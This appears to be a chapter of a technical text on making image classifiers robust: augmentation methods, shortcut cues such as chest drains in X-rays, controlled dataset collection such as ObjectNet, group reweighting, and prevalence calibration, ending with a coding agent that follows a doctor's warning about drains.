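Cutout picks a random point and blanks out a square around it. *An overview of mixing augmentation methods and augmentation strategies* (2021) explains that the share of the picture hidden varies because a square centred near the border lies partly outside the picture. Random Erasing is similar but fills the region differently, for example with random pixel values. Both methods address hidden evidence, because hiding the wheels in some copies of a bus image encourages the network to learn the windows too.

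CutMix imitates the features that a real occluder adds as well as the evidence it hides, by pasting a rectangle from one training picture into another. It also mixes the labels. With λ as the share of the first picture that remains, *MixMo* (2021) gives the new label as

λ*yᵢ* + (1 − λ)*yₖ*.

If a patch from a picture of a dog covers 30% of a picture of a cat, the training label is 70% "cat" and 30% "dog". The label is wrong if the patch shows only the grass around the dog. The patch also has sharp edges that no real scene contains, and *VoronoiPatches* (2022) warns that networks may learn to rely on them. Some methods therefore blur or blend the edges.

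AugMix addresses damaged signals. It sends the picture through several random chains of simple operations, typically three, and overlays the results on the original, as *Image Augmentation as Test Generation for Deep Learning-Based Image Retrieval Systems* (2026) describes. With *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ as the chains, the result is

*m* · *x* + (1 − *m*) · (*w*₁*c*₁(*x*) + *w*₂*c*₂(*x*) + *w*₃*c*₃(*x*)),

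where *m* and the weights *w* are random and the weights sum to one. A chain might turn the picture slightly and then reduce its number of colours. The original stays in the mixture so that the subject remains recognisable.

Pasting masks and accessories onto training images addresses both hidden evidence and changed appearance. For faces, software draws masks on bare faces, as in NIST's tests, and keeps the person's identity as the label. Training then pushes the embeddings of masked and bare photographs of the same person together. If everyone gets every colour of mask equally often, the mask also provides no information about the wearer's identity. NIST found that algorithms from after the start of the pandemic were more accurate on masked faces, but it did not examine how developers had trained them. The vehicle experiment described earlier is clearer evidence because pasting occluders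 into the training images was the only change. It raised the ResNeXt's accuracy by about 15 points.

Rendered images are made from 3D models, and generated images by networks trained to produce pictures. In principle they can address all five routes to failure, because they can show a person in an unfamiliar coat or a bus from below. But it is harder to check whether they resemble the real trait and are still labelled correctly than it is when the augmentation is a blank square.

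### How far the gains carry over

Augmentation can be very effective against a known distortion. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) trained copies of a ResNet-50, each on one distortion, to sort pictures into 16 categories, such as bear, bicycle and oven. Each network then outperformed people by a large margin on the distortion it had trained on, although the people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second.

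Training a network on one distortion hardly helped it with others. Salt-and-pepper noise turns random pixels black or white, while uniform noise adds a random amount to every pixel. The two look much alike to people, but a network trained on one did little better than chance on the other. Training on many distortions did not solve this. Two networks were each trained on eight distortions, with one of these two kinds of noise left out, and classified only 11–14% of images with the missing noise correctly. Guessing would get about 6% right, and networks trained on that noise got more than 70%.

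Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, found a pattern in such results. They measured how an alteration shifts the features in a network's last hidden layer, averaged over 100 pictures. They then calculated the distance from each test corruption to the nearest of 100,000 randomly sampled training alterations:

*d* = min over *a* of ‖*F*(*a*) − *F*(*c*)‖,

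where *F*(*a*) is the shift caused by a training alteration and *F*(*c*) the average shift caused by the corruption. Mintun and colleagues trained networks on all 512 combinations of nine basic operations. Shorter distances went with lower error, with a rank correlation above 0.6 for 12 of 15 corruptions.

Motion blur shows how this works. None of the nine operations was a blur, yet geometric ones such as shifting the picture sideways helped against motion blur, while colour changes did not. Several shifted copies laid over one another look like a smear.

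The formula uses the nearest alteration because a few suitable copies are enough. When Mintun and colleagues trained on a mix of motion blur and impulse noise (bright and dark specks), errors on images with impulse noise stayed low until its share of the mix was almost zero. Rare traits are nearly as harmful as absent ones, as noted earlier, but augmentation produces new examples in every pass through the training set and spreads them over all labels, so even a small share adds up to many varied examples.

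The result also fits the finding that training on one kind of noise did not help with the other. The distance depends on a network's features, where two distortions that look alike to people can be far apart. However, the distance predicted errors poorly for changes in brightness.

If gains depend on similarity, a benchmark that resembles the training alterations will flatter them. Mintun and colleagues tested this with ten new corruptions, chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C but equally hard for an ordinary ResNet-50. The table gives plain error rates in per cent, without the division by AlexNet's errors:

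| Training | ImageNet-C | Dissimilar corruptions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary augmentation | 58.1 | 57.7 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 |
| DeepAugment with AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 |

Patch Gaussian, which adds noise in square patches, gained 8.8 points on ImageNet-C, about the same as AugMix's 8.9. On the dissimilar corruptions, Patch Gaussian gained only 1.1 points, while AugMix gained 5.3. AugMix is the broader method, so its augmentations probably resembled more of the new corruptions. Its gains were also uneven. It cut the error rate on one kind of noise from 68.6% to 43.2% but barely changed the error rate on dark sparkles.

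More recent work has extended these methods, but the limit remains. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruption, with later versions that mix styles or spatial frequencies. In *Stylized synthetic augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025), Siedel, Regmi and colleagues combined generated pictures with style transfer, which repaints a picture in the textures of another. They reached 93.5% accuracy on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures in ten categories. Their method worked well with some standard augmentations but not with others. These tests use familiar kinds of corruption, so they do not show how the method would handle dissimilar ones. The gains may not carry over, since in the camera experiment described earlier, digital alterations that helped on ImageNet-C slightly lowered accuracy on photographs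 taken with real camera settings.

### Why erasing squares does not break a shortcut

Random erasing might seem a remedy for shortcuts as well, since it sometimes hides the cue. The chest drain example shows why this is not enough. Drains appeared in 75% of the training images with a pneumothorax and 25% of those without, so a drain tripled the odds. Suppose erasing hides the drain completely in 30% of the copies, whatever the label. A visible drain then appears in 52.5% of the copies with a pneumothorax and 17.5% of those without. The ratio is still

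0.525 / 0.175 = 3.

Erasing hides the cue equally often under both labels, so a drain that remains visible is as informative as before.

Erasing squares from training images does weaken the evidence that a missing drain provides against a pneumothorax. The factor for "no visible drain" rises from 0.33 to 0.475 / 0.825, or 0.58. A new patient whose lungs alone suggest a probability of 67% would get 54% instead of 40%, which is above the 50% threshold. But this assumes that the network cannot distinguish an erased drain from an absent one. If it learns that a blank square may hide something, a complete image without a drain counts against a pneumothorax as strongly as before. A single square would also rarely cover a whole drain.

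Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2022), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, found the same partial effect with a shortcut in ImageNet. Many training pictures labelled "carton" carry a watermark in Chinese characters, probably because they come from the websites of box factories. Li and colleagues added a similar transparent watermark to every test picture. The results for ResNet-50 were:

| Training | Accuracy without watermark (%) | Overall drop with watermark (points) | Rise on cartons (points) |
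|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1 | 26.7 | 40 |
| Cutout | 77.0 | 18.0 | 32 |
| CutMix | 78.5 | 14.8 | 22 |
| AugMix | 77.5 | 16.8 | 36 |

The overall drop combines the effect of the shortcut with the effect of the watermark covering part of the picture. The last column isolates the shortcut better, because the watermark made cartons easier to recognise even though it hid part of them. All three methods reduced this effect, but none came close to removing it. Four versions of a much larger transformer lost only 3.1–4.9 points overall, but the watermark still raised their accuracy on cartons by 8–30 points.

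A cue spread over the whole image is even harder to hide. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (2025) reports that thirteen alterations of brightness and texture only marginally reduced networks' ability to recognise which collection a chest X-ray came from. This ability had inflated the pneumonia results from Mount Sinai and NIH. The paper also cites Liu and He, who found that random crops, Mixup and CutMix made networks better at identifying the source of an image. Augmentation encourages networks to use features that survive alteration, which can include traces left by the scanner.

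### Altering the shortcut itself

To break the link between drains and pneumothorax, software would have to add and remove drains until they were equally common in images labelled with and without pneumothorax. A drain would then no longer affect the odds of pneumothorax. As with the devices erased from children's X-rays, however, a model could learn to use any trace of the edits as a new cue.

Targeted edits work well when they can be made exactly. Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, pasted land birds and water birds onto photographs of land and water. The background matched the bird in 95% of the training images, and a watermark matched it in 90%. A ResNet-50 with standard training classified 66.5% of images correctly in its worst group, where the background and watermark both matched the wrong kind of bird. When edits made the background and watermark independent of the label, this rose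 to 98.2%. Edits drawn at random from a mixed library raised it to only 76.3%.

Editing only one cue can make other errors more common. In Alavi's simplified model, a cue that matches the label with probability ρ gets the weight log(ρ / (1 − ρ)), and the classifier adds up the weights for and against each answer. The background then has a weight of 2.9 and the watermark 2.2. Suppose the bird itself points to the right answer with a weight of 1.4. If only the watermark is misleading, the total is

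1.4 + 2.9 − 2.2 = 2.1,

and the answer is right. After edits remove the influence of the background, the total is 1.4 − 2.2 = −0.8, and the answer is wrong. The background was a shortcut too, but here it had been outvoting the watermark.

The same thing happened with the bird photographs, on a smaller scale. Editing only the background lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on images where only the watermark was misleading. Editing only the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on images where only the background was misleading. Accuracy in the worst-performing group still rose in both cases. In another test, Alavi added eight artificial shortcuts to pictures of cats and dogs and edited four of those shortcuts. Accuracy fell by 42.4 points on images where only unedited shortcuts were misleading.

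Li and colleagues had named this the Whac-A-Mole problem, after the arcade game. Training on pictures with replaced textures should reduce reliance on texture, but in their results it also increased the watermark's effect on cartons from 40 points to 52. The new experiments are a closer test because Alavi controlled every cue. But they come from a single-author preprint, and Alavi discloses that AI tools helped with the proofs, code and experiments.

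Targeted edits also depend heavily on correct labels. In some images, Alavi replaced the bird with one of the other kind but kept the old label, as a faulty editing program might. When only the background was edited, an error rate of 5% lowered accuracy in the worst group from 93.4% to 63.4%. When both cues were edited, training still worked with more errors, because the network had no useful shortcut left.

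### Categories that lose accuracy

A standard augmentation can harm some categories while improving the average. Random cropping cuts out part of a picture, often as little as 8% of its area, and enlarges it. Balestriero and colleagues found that it lowered a ResNet50's accuracy on barn spiders from 68% to 46%. The effect varied between network designs. The share of ImageNet categories for which they could statistically reject the claim that cropping had improved accuracy was 4.5% with ResNet50, 1.0% with a small vision transformer and 0.1% with a small ConvNeXt.

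Much of the apparent harm from data augmentation came from ambiguous labels. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation*, counted an answer as correct if it matched any plausible label for the picture. The average drop in accuracy in the 50 worst-affected categories then shrank from five points to one. The model even recognised barn spiders best with the strongest cropping.

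Some of the harm was real, and it could affect a different category from the one whose labels had become false. For example, a close crop of a car may show only a wheel but keep the label "car". The network then learns to classify wheels as cars, so accuracy falls on pictures of wheels.

This explains why it did not help to turn cropping off for the categories that lost accuracy, as Balestriero and colleagues had done. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated this, accuracy in the 50 worst-affected categories fell further, from 53.9% to 43.0%. They then weakened cropping for 50 categories that the network had begun to name too often, such as "car" in the example. Accuracy in the affected categories rose to 56.3%, and the overall average fell by only 0.1 points. Cropping all pictures more mildly raised accuracy in the affected categories to 59.1% but lowered the overall average by about two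 points. *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation* (2024) reports that another training method also reduced such uneven effects on five datasets.

These studies compare categories of object rather than disruptive traits, but the same thing could happen in medicine. A blur that leaves an enlarged heart visible might erase the thin line at the edge of a collapsed lung. The blurred copy would still be labelled "pneumothorax", and the network could fit that label only by using another cue, such as a chest drain.

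### Generated training images

Image generators offer a way to produce examples of rare cases, but they also need examples to learn from. Gupta and Brown (2026), in *When Generative Augmentation Hurts*, tested what happens when these are scarce. They took photographs of 37 breeds of cat and dog and cut the training set to 20 pictures for three breeds and 50 for five others. The remaining breeds kept about 155 each. They then added 500 artificial pictures for each rare breed and trained a ResNet-50 three times under each condition:

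| Added pictures | Accuracy on rare breeds (%) | Gap to common breeds (points) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 12.8 |
| Flips, rotations, colour changes and blur | 79.1 | 14.8 |
| FastGAN | 77.8 | 15.4 |
| Stable Diffusion | 82.7 | 11.1 |

FastGAN, a generator that Gupta and Brown trained from scratch on each rare breed, made the gap significantly wider. For the breeds with 20 photographs, the features of its pictures formed a few tight clusters away from those of real cats, which suggests that it kept producing near-copies of a few unrealistic images.

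Stable Diffusion did better, probably because it had already been trained on a huge number of other pictures and needed the photographs only for fine-tuning. But its improvement was not statistically significant with three training runs. The conventional alterations did not clearly help or harm.

Added pictures may also fail to help when only the rare breeds receive them, as in this experiment. If a network can tell artificial pictures from real ones, it still has 20 real-looking examples of one breed and 155 of another, so the imbalance remains. Gupta and Brown did not test this explanation, but a developer could do so by adding generated pictures to the common breeds too.

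More real data can make generated images more useful. *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection* (2026) reports adding 40,000 generated image slices, balanced by demographic group, to 58,499 real ones. The average Matthews correlation coefficient (where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance) over ten groups defined by sex and age rose from 0.784 to 0.852, and the worst group's rose from 0.172 to 0.33. That group improved most but remained far behind. Because the groups differ by age and sex, the experiment supports using generated images for drains or wheelchairs only by analogy.

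Generated edits can also fail to change what they should. When Alavi edited the bird photographs with an image generator, accuracy in the worst group was 78.9%, compared with 98.0% for exact edits. The generator rarely damaged the bird or other main object, but across the datasets only 14–43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had switched the background to the other type. A developer who counted the accepted edits would have greatly overestimated how much the training had weakened the shortcut.

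Recombining real pictures avoids some of this. *ForAug* (2025) describes training on controlled compositions of objects and backgrounds, which raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 6.0 points for larger transformers. The improvement was greatest when the other augmentation was weak or moderate. Methods that address the same weakness overlap, so their gains do not simply add up.

### Turning the picture and turning the object

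Rotating a photograph of a bus produces a sideways bus, but never its roof. A camera maps a point at (*X*, *Y*, *Z*), where *Z* is its distance along the line of sight, to the position

(*x*, *y*) = (*X*/*Z*, *Y*/*Z*)

in the picture. Turning the picture by an angle θ moves this position to

(*x* cos θ − *y* sin θ, *x* sin θ + *y* cos θ).

Software can rotate a photograph of a bus using the picture alone. Turning the bus itself about its vertical axis moves each point to a position that depends on its distance from the camera, which the photograph does not record. The photograph also has no pixels for the far side of the bus.

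By the earlier calculation, photographs that show an object from every side, with its axis tilted by at most 15°, cover 1.7% of all orientations. Rotating these flat images through a full circle raises the share to sin 15°, or about 26%. It can't supply the other 74%, which includes the view from a drone directly overhead, because it turns the object's axis around the line of sight without tipping it further towards the camera or away from it.

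Rendering can supply these views, but in the fire truck experiment, training on rendered poses helped little with new objects of the same kind. An image generator can also use a picture of the front of a bus to draw its likely back, based on other buses. That image may be enough for learning to recognise buses but useless for checking this one for damage.

### Networks that respect rotation

With augmentation, a network still has to learn the same pattern again at each angle. Engineers can instead build how patterns change under rotation into the network's layers. The simple filter described earlier outputs 200 at a vertical edge but 0 after the picture turns by 90°. A rotation-respecting layer applies the same filter in four directions and keeps all four outputs. When the picture turns, the 200 moves from one output to another instead of disappearing.

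Mathematicians call this equivariance. If *R* turns the picture by 90° and *P* rearranges the outputs accordingly, then

*f*(*R*x) = *P* *f*(*x*).

If the network keeps only the largest of the four outputs, the answer is 200 in both cases. This is invariance, *f*(*R*x) = *f*(*x*), and it discards the direction.

Whether to use an invariant or an equivariant network depends on the task. An invariant network suits cell images, which have no natural top, but it cannot tell a 6 from a 9 if they are exact rotations of each other. An equivariant network can still work for a fall alarm because its outputs preserve direction.

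Unlike augmentation, such a design makes the relation hold for every picture, including kinds that were never in the training set. The relation is exact only for turns of 90°, which map a square grid of pixels onto itself. Other angles need interpolation, and finer steps need more copies of each filter and more computation. Augmentation is less certain but more flexible, because a developer can limit it to tilts of up to 15°, so that the network tolerates a crooked camera without treating upright and upside-down pictures as the same.

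An ordinary network can also become invariant to quarter turns without retraining. Software runs it on the picture in all four positions and averages the scores:

(1/4) · [*f*(*x*) + *f*(*R*x) + *f*(*R*²x) + *f*(*R*³x)].

A network's outputs can be averaged over four copies of the image, each rotated a quarter turn from the last. Turning the input by a quarter turn only changes the order of the four outputs, so the average stays the same. This takes four times the computation, and the stable answer can still be wrong. If the network recognises a bus only when it is upright, the wrong outputs from the other three copies may outweigh the correct one.

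## What dataset design and reweighting fix and what they do not

A developer can leave the pictures unaltered and change which ones go into the training set or how much each one counts during training. Both approaches have to deal with traits that occur together, such as a mask on a face seen from the side.

### How quickly combinations become rare

Suppose one picture in 1,000 shows a welding visor and one in 1,000 shows a person upside down. If the two traits are independent, one picture in a million shows both. A collection of a billion pictures would contain about 1,000 of these. If a third independent trait were equally rare, only about one picture in the collection would show all three.

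Each additional yes-or-no trait doubles the number of combinations, so ten traits make 1,024 combinations and twenty make more than a million. A dataset with 100 pictures of every combination of ten traits for each of 313 kinds of object would need about 32 million pictures.

Real traits are rarely independent. Hard hats and reflective vests appear together far more often than this arithmetic predicts, while other pairs almost never do.

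Any particular combination of rare traits is rare, but pictures with some such combination can be common. If 1,000 independent traits each occur in one picture in 1,000, about 63% of pictures show at least one of them and about 26% show at least two. A developer can't collect every combination in advance, so the network has to classify pictures with combinations that were not in its training data.

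### Familiar objects from unfamiliar sides

*When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations* (2020), by Madan and colleagues, tested whether convolutional networks can recognise pairings of object category and viewpoint that were missing from their training pictures. The networks learned to name both the category and the viewpoint. For example, the training pictures might show buses from the front and lorries from behind, and the test would then show buses from behind.

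Madan and colleagues varied the number of pairings in the training set but kept the number of pictures the same, and tested all the networks on the same unseen pairings. Training on more pairings significantly improved accuracy on the unseen ones but reduced it on the pairings used in training. The reduction makes sense because each training pairing has fewer pictures when there are more pairings. For example, 10,000 pictures give 400 for each of 25 pairings but only 200 for each of 50.

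A developer with a fixed budget should therefore prefer many pairings with few pictures of each if the system will encounter new pairings in use. Few pairings with many pictures of each would look better when tested on pictures from the same source as the training pictures.

A single network trained to name both the object and the viewpoint did better on familiar pairings of the two, while two separate networks did significantly better on unseen pairings. This may be because the features for naming a bus should stay the same from every side, whereas the features for naming the viewpoint have to change. The networks were convolutional ones from 2020, so the finding may not carry over to large transformers.

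### ObjectNet and controlled collection

Controlled collection means varying traits on purpose when taking the pictures. Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019), in *ObjectNet*, did this to create the test set of household objects mentioned at the start. Most collections consist of photographs that people chose to share online, so chairs usually stand upright in living rooms. To break such links, Barbu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to photograph objects in their homes and drew three properties at random for each picture:

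- the room (kitchen, living room, bedroom or bathroom)
- one of three viewpoints (from above, from the side or at 45°)
- one of 50 rotations of the object

An app drew a box over the phone's camera view to show how the object should lie. Workers matched the rotation to within about 20°.

Barbu and colleagues kept 50,000 of 95,824 pictures. They rejected many because workers who did not have the object had photographed a screen instead, or because many workers in the same office had used the same backgrounds. Wages for all 95,824 pictures would have come to roughly $24,000, at about 1.5 minutes per picture and $10 an hour.

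The three properties make 600 combinations for each kind of object, or 187,800 for all 313 kinds, so the 50,000 pictures cover at most 27% of them. Choosing combinations at random can still break the link between an object and its usual room. It also breaks links with anything that comes with the room, such as tiles, even though tiles were not on the list.

Six networks trained on ImageNet, from AlexNet (2012) to PNASNet-5L (2018), were 40–45 percentage points less accurate on ObjectNet than on ImageNet across the 113 kinds of object that both collections contain. In a preliminary test, seven people named about 95% of the objects correctly.

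Barbu and colleagues attribute the drop to rotation, room and viewpoint. ResNet-152's accuracy differed by about 20 percentage points between the best and worst rotations, and by about 15 between the best and worst rooms and between the best and worst viewpoints. But they ranked the settings separately for each kind of object before averaging, which produces a gap even when the settings are equally hard. With 29% accuracy overall and about 40 pictures per object and room, chance alone would typically put the best of four rooms more than 10 points above the worst, so these gaps are weak evidence of how much each property matters.

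Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, raised a different objection. Many ObjectNet pictures contain several objects, while the networks were trained on pictures that often show only one. He drew boxes around the named objects in 18,574 pictures and tested the networks on the boxed areas alone. This recovered about 10–15 points of the loss. For bananas, accuracy rose from 27% on whole pictures to 70% on boxes. Even on his most generous assumptions, a gap of at least 15 points remained. Cropping also removes most of the room, so the improvement could come from removing competing objects or an unfamiliar background.

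ObjectNet's licence forbids training on its pictures, but Barbu and colleagues made one exception to see how much training would help. They retrained the last layer of ResNet-152, which raised accuracy from 29% to 39% with eight pictures per kind of object and to 50% with 64. On 11 other datasets, eight pictures per label had typically added about 37 points. New weights in the last layer can only recombine existing features, so training the whole network might have achieved more.

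Controlled collection requires a list of traits to vary, and even in ObjectNet some traits remain linked to the type of object. Workers held some types in their hands more often than others, some types tend to have particular colours, and some are hard to balance in an unusual position. Barbu and colleagues also left out objects that were too large, fragile or dangerous to move. Hospitals face a stricter limit, because doctors cannot insert drains at random to balance a dataset.

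### Web-scale training and effective robustness

The gap on ObjectNet has since closed for the strongest models. *Perception Encoder* (2025) describes a model with 1.9 billion parameters in its image network, trained on 5.4 billion web images with accompanying text. The model scored 85.4% on ImageNet, 88.2% on the 113 ObjectNet classes shared with ImageNet, and 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet classes.

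The usual ObjectNet figure covers only the 113 kinds of object it shares with ImageNet, which favours models that are good at ImageNet's labels. InternVL-C, another model trained on web data, scored 80.6% on these and 67.2% on all 313. ImageNet's 1,000 labels include many similar dog breeds, so the scores don't mean that ObjectNet has become easier than ImageNet.

A more accurate model usually does better on unusual pictures too, so a high score there may reflect better recognition in general. Effective robustness measures what is left after allowing for this:

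effective robustness = accuracy on the new test − β(accuracy on the standard test),

where β is a curve that gives the accuracy on the new test expected of an ordinary model with that standard accuracy. Researchers usually fit the curve to models trained only on the standard collection.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ordinary models scoring 80% on ImageNet score 45% on a new test, and those scoring 85% score 52%. A model that scores 80% and 65% has an effective robustness of 20 points, while one that scores 85% and 52% has an effective robustness of zero, even though it beats the ordinary 80% models on both tests. The result depends on which models the researchers use for the curve, and it becomes unreliable where few ordinary models reach the same accuracy on the standard test.

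When models trained on web data score well by this measure, varied pictures may have taught them features that hold up under new conditions, or the web may simply contain many pictures like those in the test. LAION-C uses artificial alterations because of the second possibility. The same possibility is a concern with ObjectNet, whose pictures have long been available online. Barbu and colleagues gave each one a red border one pixel wide so that others could trace copies in training sets, but the border cannot reveal similar photographs taken by other people, such as those of overturned chairs.

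Researchers could separate the two explanations by removing the training pictures most similar to the test, retraining, and comparing the result with a model that lost the same number of pictures at random. If accuracy fell much further when the similar pictures were removed, similarity would explain much of the success. The answer matters most for traits that hardly appear on the web, such as drains in newborn babies. If a model's robustness comes from similar pictures, adding more ordinary web photographs will not help with these traits.

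The number of training pictures does not fully explain the scores. InternVL-C learned from about as many pictures as the largest Perception Encoder model but scored 7.6 points lower on the shared kinds of object. SigLIP2 learned from about twice as many and scored 88.0%, almost the same as Perception Encoder. Resolution and training methods also differed between these models. In a separate test of a smaller Perception Encoder, stronger cropping, colour changes and mirroring added 2.4 points on ObjectNet, despite the huge training set.

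The main advantage of very large training sets over controlled collection is that nobody has to list the relevant traits in advance. They also helped with unusual poses, but they cover only what people photograph and publish. The largest Perception Encoder model scored 62.3% with 58 labels on Dollar Street, a collection of pictures from under-represented populations. Harder labels may explain part of the difference from its ObjectNet score.

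### Recording the traits

Trait annotation means recording which traits each picture shows, in addition to its label. It lets a developer calculate accuracy for each subgroup and find the worst, but it does not change the network.

The difficulty is getting enough pictures. If a system gets 90% of 50 pictures right, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points. With 1,000 pictures, it is about 2. To find 50 pictures with a trait that occurs once in 1,000, annotators would have to look through about 50,000 randomly chosen pictures. For a combination that occurs once in a million, they would need 50 million.

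Recording traits when a picture is taken requires less work than labelling them afterwards. ObjectNet did this automatically, since its app specified the room and rotation for each picture. Another option is to annotate a small sample by hand and train a second network to label the rest.

Errors in these labels affect the groups unequally. Suppose 5% of chest X-rays show a drain, and a detector finds all of them but also flags 3% of the others. The "no drain" group then contains no errors, but more than a third of the "drain" group show no drain.

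### Balancing groups and protecting the worst one

Once traits have labels, a developer can balance the groups. Suppose a training set contains 1,000 chest X-rays with a pneumothorax, 750 of which show a drain, and 1,000 without a pneumothorax, 250 of which show a drain. Counting each image in the two smaller groups three times gives each of the four groups a weight of 750, so the presence of a drain no longer changes the odds of a pneumothorax in the weighted data.

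Repeated pictures contain no new patients, however. A common estimate of what a weighted collection is worth is its effective size,

(Σ *wᵢ*)² / Σ *wᵢ*²,

where *wᵢ* is the weight of picture *i*. The 2,000 X-rays are worth about 1,500 equally weighted ones, which is a modest price. But if only 10 of 1,000 pictures show a trait, balancing gives each of them a weight of 99, and the whole collection is worth only about 40. The network may then learn details of those ten pictures instead of learning to handle the trait.

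Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, does not fix the weights in advance. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, while group DRO looks for the network *f* whose largest group loss is smallest:

min over *f* of max over *g* of (1/*n_g*) Σ L(*yᵢ*, *f*(*xᵢ*)),

where *g* is a group, *n_g* is the number of pictures in it, and the sum runs over those pictures.

The simple model used earlier to show how tempting a shortcut is gives an example. Suppose the trait matches the label in 95% of the training images and contradicts it in the rest. The table compares a classifier that gives the trait the same weight as the label's own feature with one that ignores the trait, using error rates in per cent in place of losses:

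| | Trait matches label | Trait contradicts label | Average | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the trait | 2.3 | 50.0 | 4.7 | 50.0 |
| Ignores the trait | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Ordinary training prefers the first classifier because its average is lower. Group DRO prefers the second because its worst group does better.

The training program gives every group a weight and repeatedly multiplies it by exp(η*L_g*), where *L_g* is the group's current loss and η is a small step size. It then rescales the weights to sum to one. If two groups start at 0.5 each and have losses of 0.2 and 1.2, a step size of 0.1 changes their weights to about 0.475 and 0.525. The network then learns a little more from the second group, and the program adjusts the weights again.

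Accepting a higher average error gives a guarantee about changes in the mix of groups. If future images come from the same groups, in any proportions, the average loss cannot exceed the largest group loss. This limit would still hold at a hospital where more patients have no drain. But it applies to the true group losses, and ten pictures are too few to estimate a group's loss well.

A large network can also memorise its training pictures. Reweighting the groups then has little effect because the loss is already close to zero in every group, even if the network fails on new pictures from the smallest group. Developers therefore need to limit memorisation, for example by ending training early, and measure accuracy for each group on pictures not used in training.

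Group DRO needs a group label for every training picture. Ten yes-or-no traits and two diagnoses would make 2,048 groups, many of them empty, and an empty group has no loss to minimise. Deep feature reweighting needs group labels for only a small set of pictures, balanced across groups. It trains a network in the ordinary way, freezes everything except the last layer, and retrains that layer on the balanced set. This works only if the frozen layers have already learned the features of the disease.

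### Prevalence calibration for chest drains

In *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, Kina and Petersen (2026) correct the network's output without changing any part of the network. They say the scores for images with and without a drain reflect each group's disease rate in training, such as 75% and 25%.

Their correction converts a score *r* from the disease rate in its own group, π_g, to a common rate, π*:

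corrected score = (π*/π_g) *r* / [ (π*/π_g) *r* + ((1 − π*)/(1 − π_g)) (1 − *r*) ].

In the earlier example, a patient without a drain had a probability of 67% from the lungs alone, but the system gave 40%. With π_g = 0.25 and π* = 0.5, the correction gives

(2 × 0.4) / (2 × 0.4 + 0.667 × 0.6) = 0.67,

which restores the missing evidence. For a patient with a drain and a score of 60%, π_g is 0.75 and the corrected score is 33%, again the value from the lungs alone. A hospital can choose π* to match its own patients. If only 10% of them had a pneumothorax, the first patient's corrected score would be 18%.

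Kina and Petersen fitted a correction curve for each group on a validation set, giving images with and without the disease equal total weight. In their main experiment, they trained a DenseNet-121 on 2,307 X-rays from CheXpert. As in the invented example, drains appeared in 75% of the images with a pneumothorax and 25% of the others. They divided the 100 test images equally among the four combinations of drain and pneumothorax.

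The two AUROCs each use half of the test images. The aligned AUROC compares diseased patients with a drain to healthy patients without one, so a model that relies on drains scores higher. The misaligned AUROC compares diseased patients without a drain to healthy patients with one, so relying on drains lowers the score.

| | Aligned AUROC | Misaligned AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 | 0.995 | 0.226 |
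| DenseNet-121, corrected | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| MedSigLIP | 0.893 | 0.568 |
| MedSigLIP, corrected | 0.757 | 0.874 |

Before the correction, the DenseNet gave the healthy patient with a drain the higher score in 77% of the misaligned pairs. Kina and Petersen write that the correction raises both AUROCs to 0.73, but the aligned AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.73. This drop is not a reason to reject the method, because most of the 0.995 came from detecting drains.

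The correction also worked better than deep feature reweighting, which reached 0.806 on aligned and 0.452 on misaligned images with the DenseNet. Kina and Petersen conclude that the network had learned signs of the disease, but that its final layers gave drains too much weight.

After the correction, MedSigLIP, a large medical model whose image network was not retrained, did better on misaligned images than on aligned ones. The correction may have gone too far, so that a missing drain now counted in favour of a pneumothorax. Another possible explanation is that pneumothoraces with a drain are harder to see because the lung has partly re-expanded.

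A correction curve normally keeps the order of the scores within its group, so it can change the ranking only between a patient with a drain and one without. In an emergency department where nobody has a drain yet, the AUROC would therefore stay the same. The probabilities would be more realistic, though, so fewer new patients would fall below the alarm threshold.

The method requires a validation set with drain labels and information about whether each new patient has a drain. Kina and Petersen labelled CheXpert's drains with a network that had an AUROC of 0.84 on 60 test images, and kept only the images with the most confident predictions, so the drains in the experiment were probably easier to see than usual. The results are also imprecise because each combination had only about 25 test images.

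### Coding agents and a shortcut that a doctor named

Building a balanced dataset or a correction curve is technical work, but someone first has to suspect the trait. *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (Zhao, Cornejo Merodio and colleagues, 2026) separated the technical work from the suspicion. In its system, doctors describe the model they want in ordinary language, and a coding agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 writes the programs and trains the model. For each task, the agent had up to 30 training runs of 30 minutes each. It kept a change only if the change improved a chosen measure on validation images, and never had access to the test images.

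One of the 12 tasks was to detect pneumothorax in the NIH chest X-rays, which lack drain labels. A doctor warned that the model might rely on drains and asked for less dependence on them. The agent proposed training a drain detector on a small public dataset, and the doctor agreed. On test images, the detector found every drain and was 97.1% accurate overall.

The agent then used the detector's labels to balance the four groups. It added adversarial training, in which a second part of the network is trained to recognise drains from the features, and the main part is trained to produce features that make this difficult. It also used Mixup and less certain training labels, which discouraged overconfident answers.

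The partial correlation between drains and the model's predictions fell from 0.53 to 0.07. The share of false alarms that occurred on images with drains fell from 40% to 19%, close to the 16% that Zhao and colleagues would expect if drains had no influence. On images without drains, the model had a higher AUROC in all five test collections than a model built without the doctor's warning. The AUROC rose from 0.817 to 0.861 on SIIM-ACR, from 0.873 to 0.963 on VinDr-CXR and from 0.701 to 0.898 on X-rays from Nagoya.

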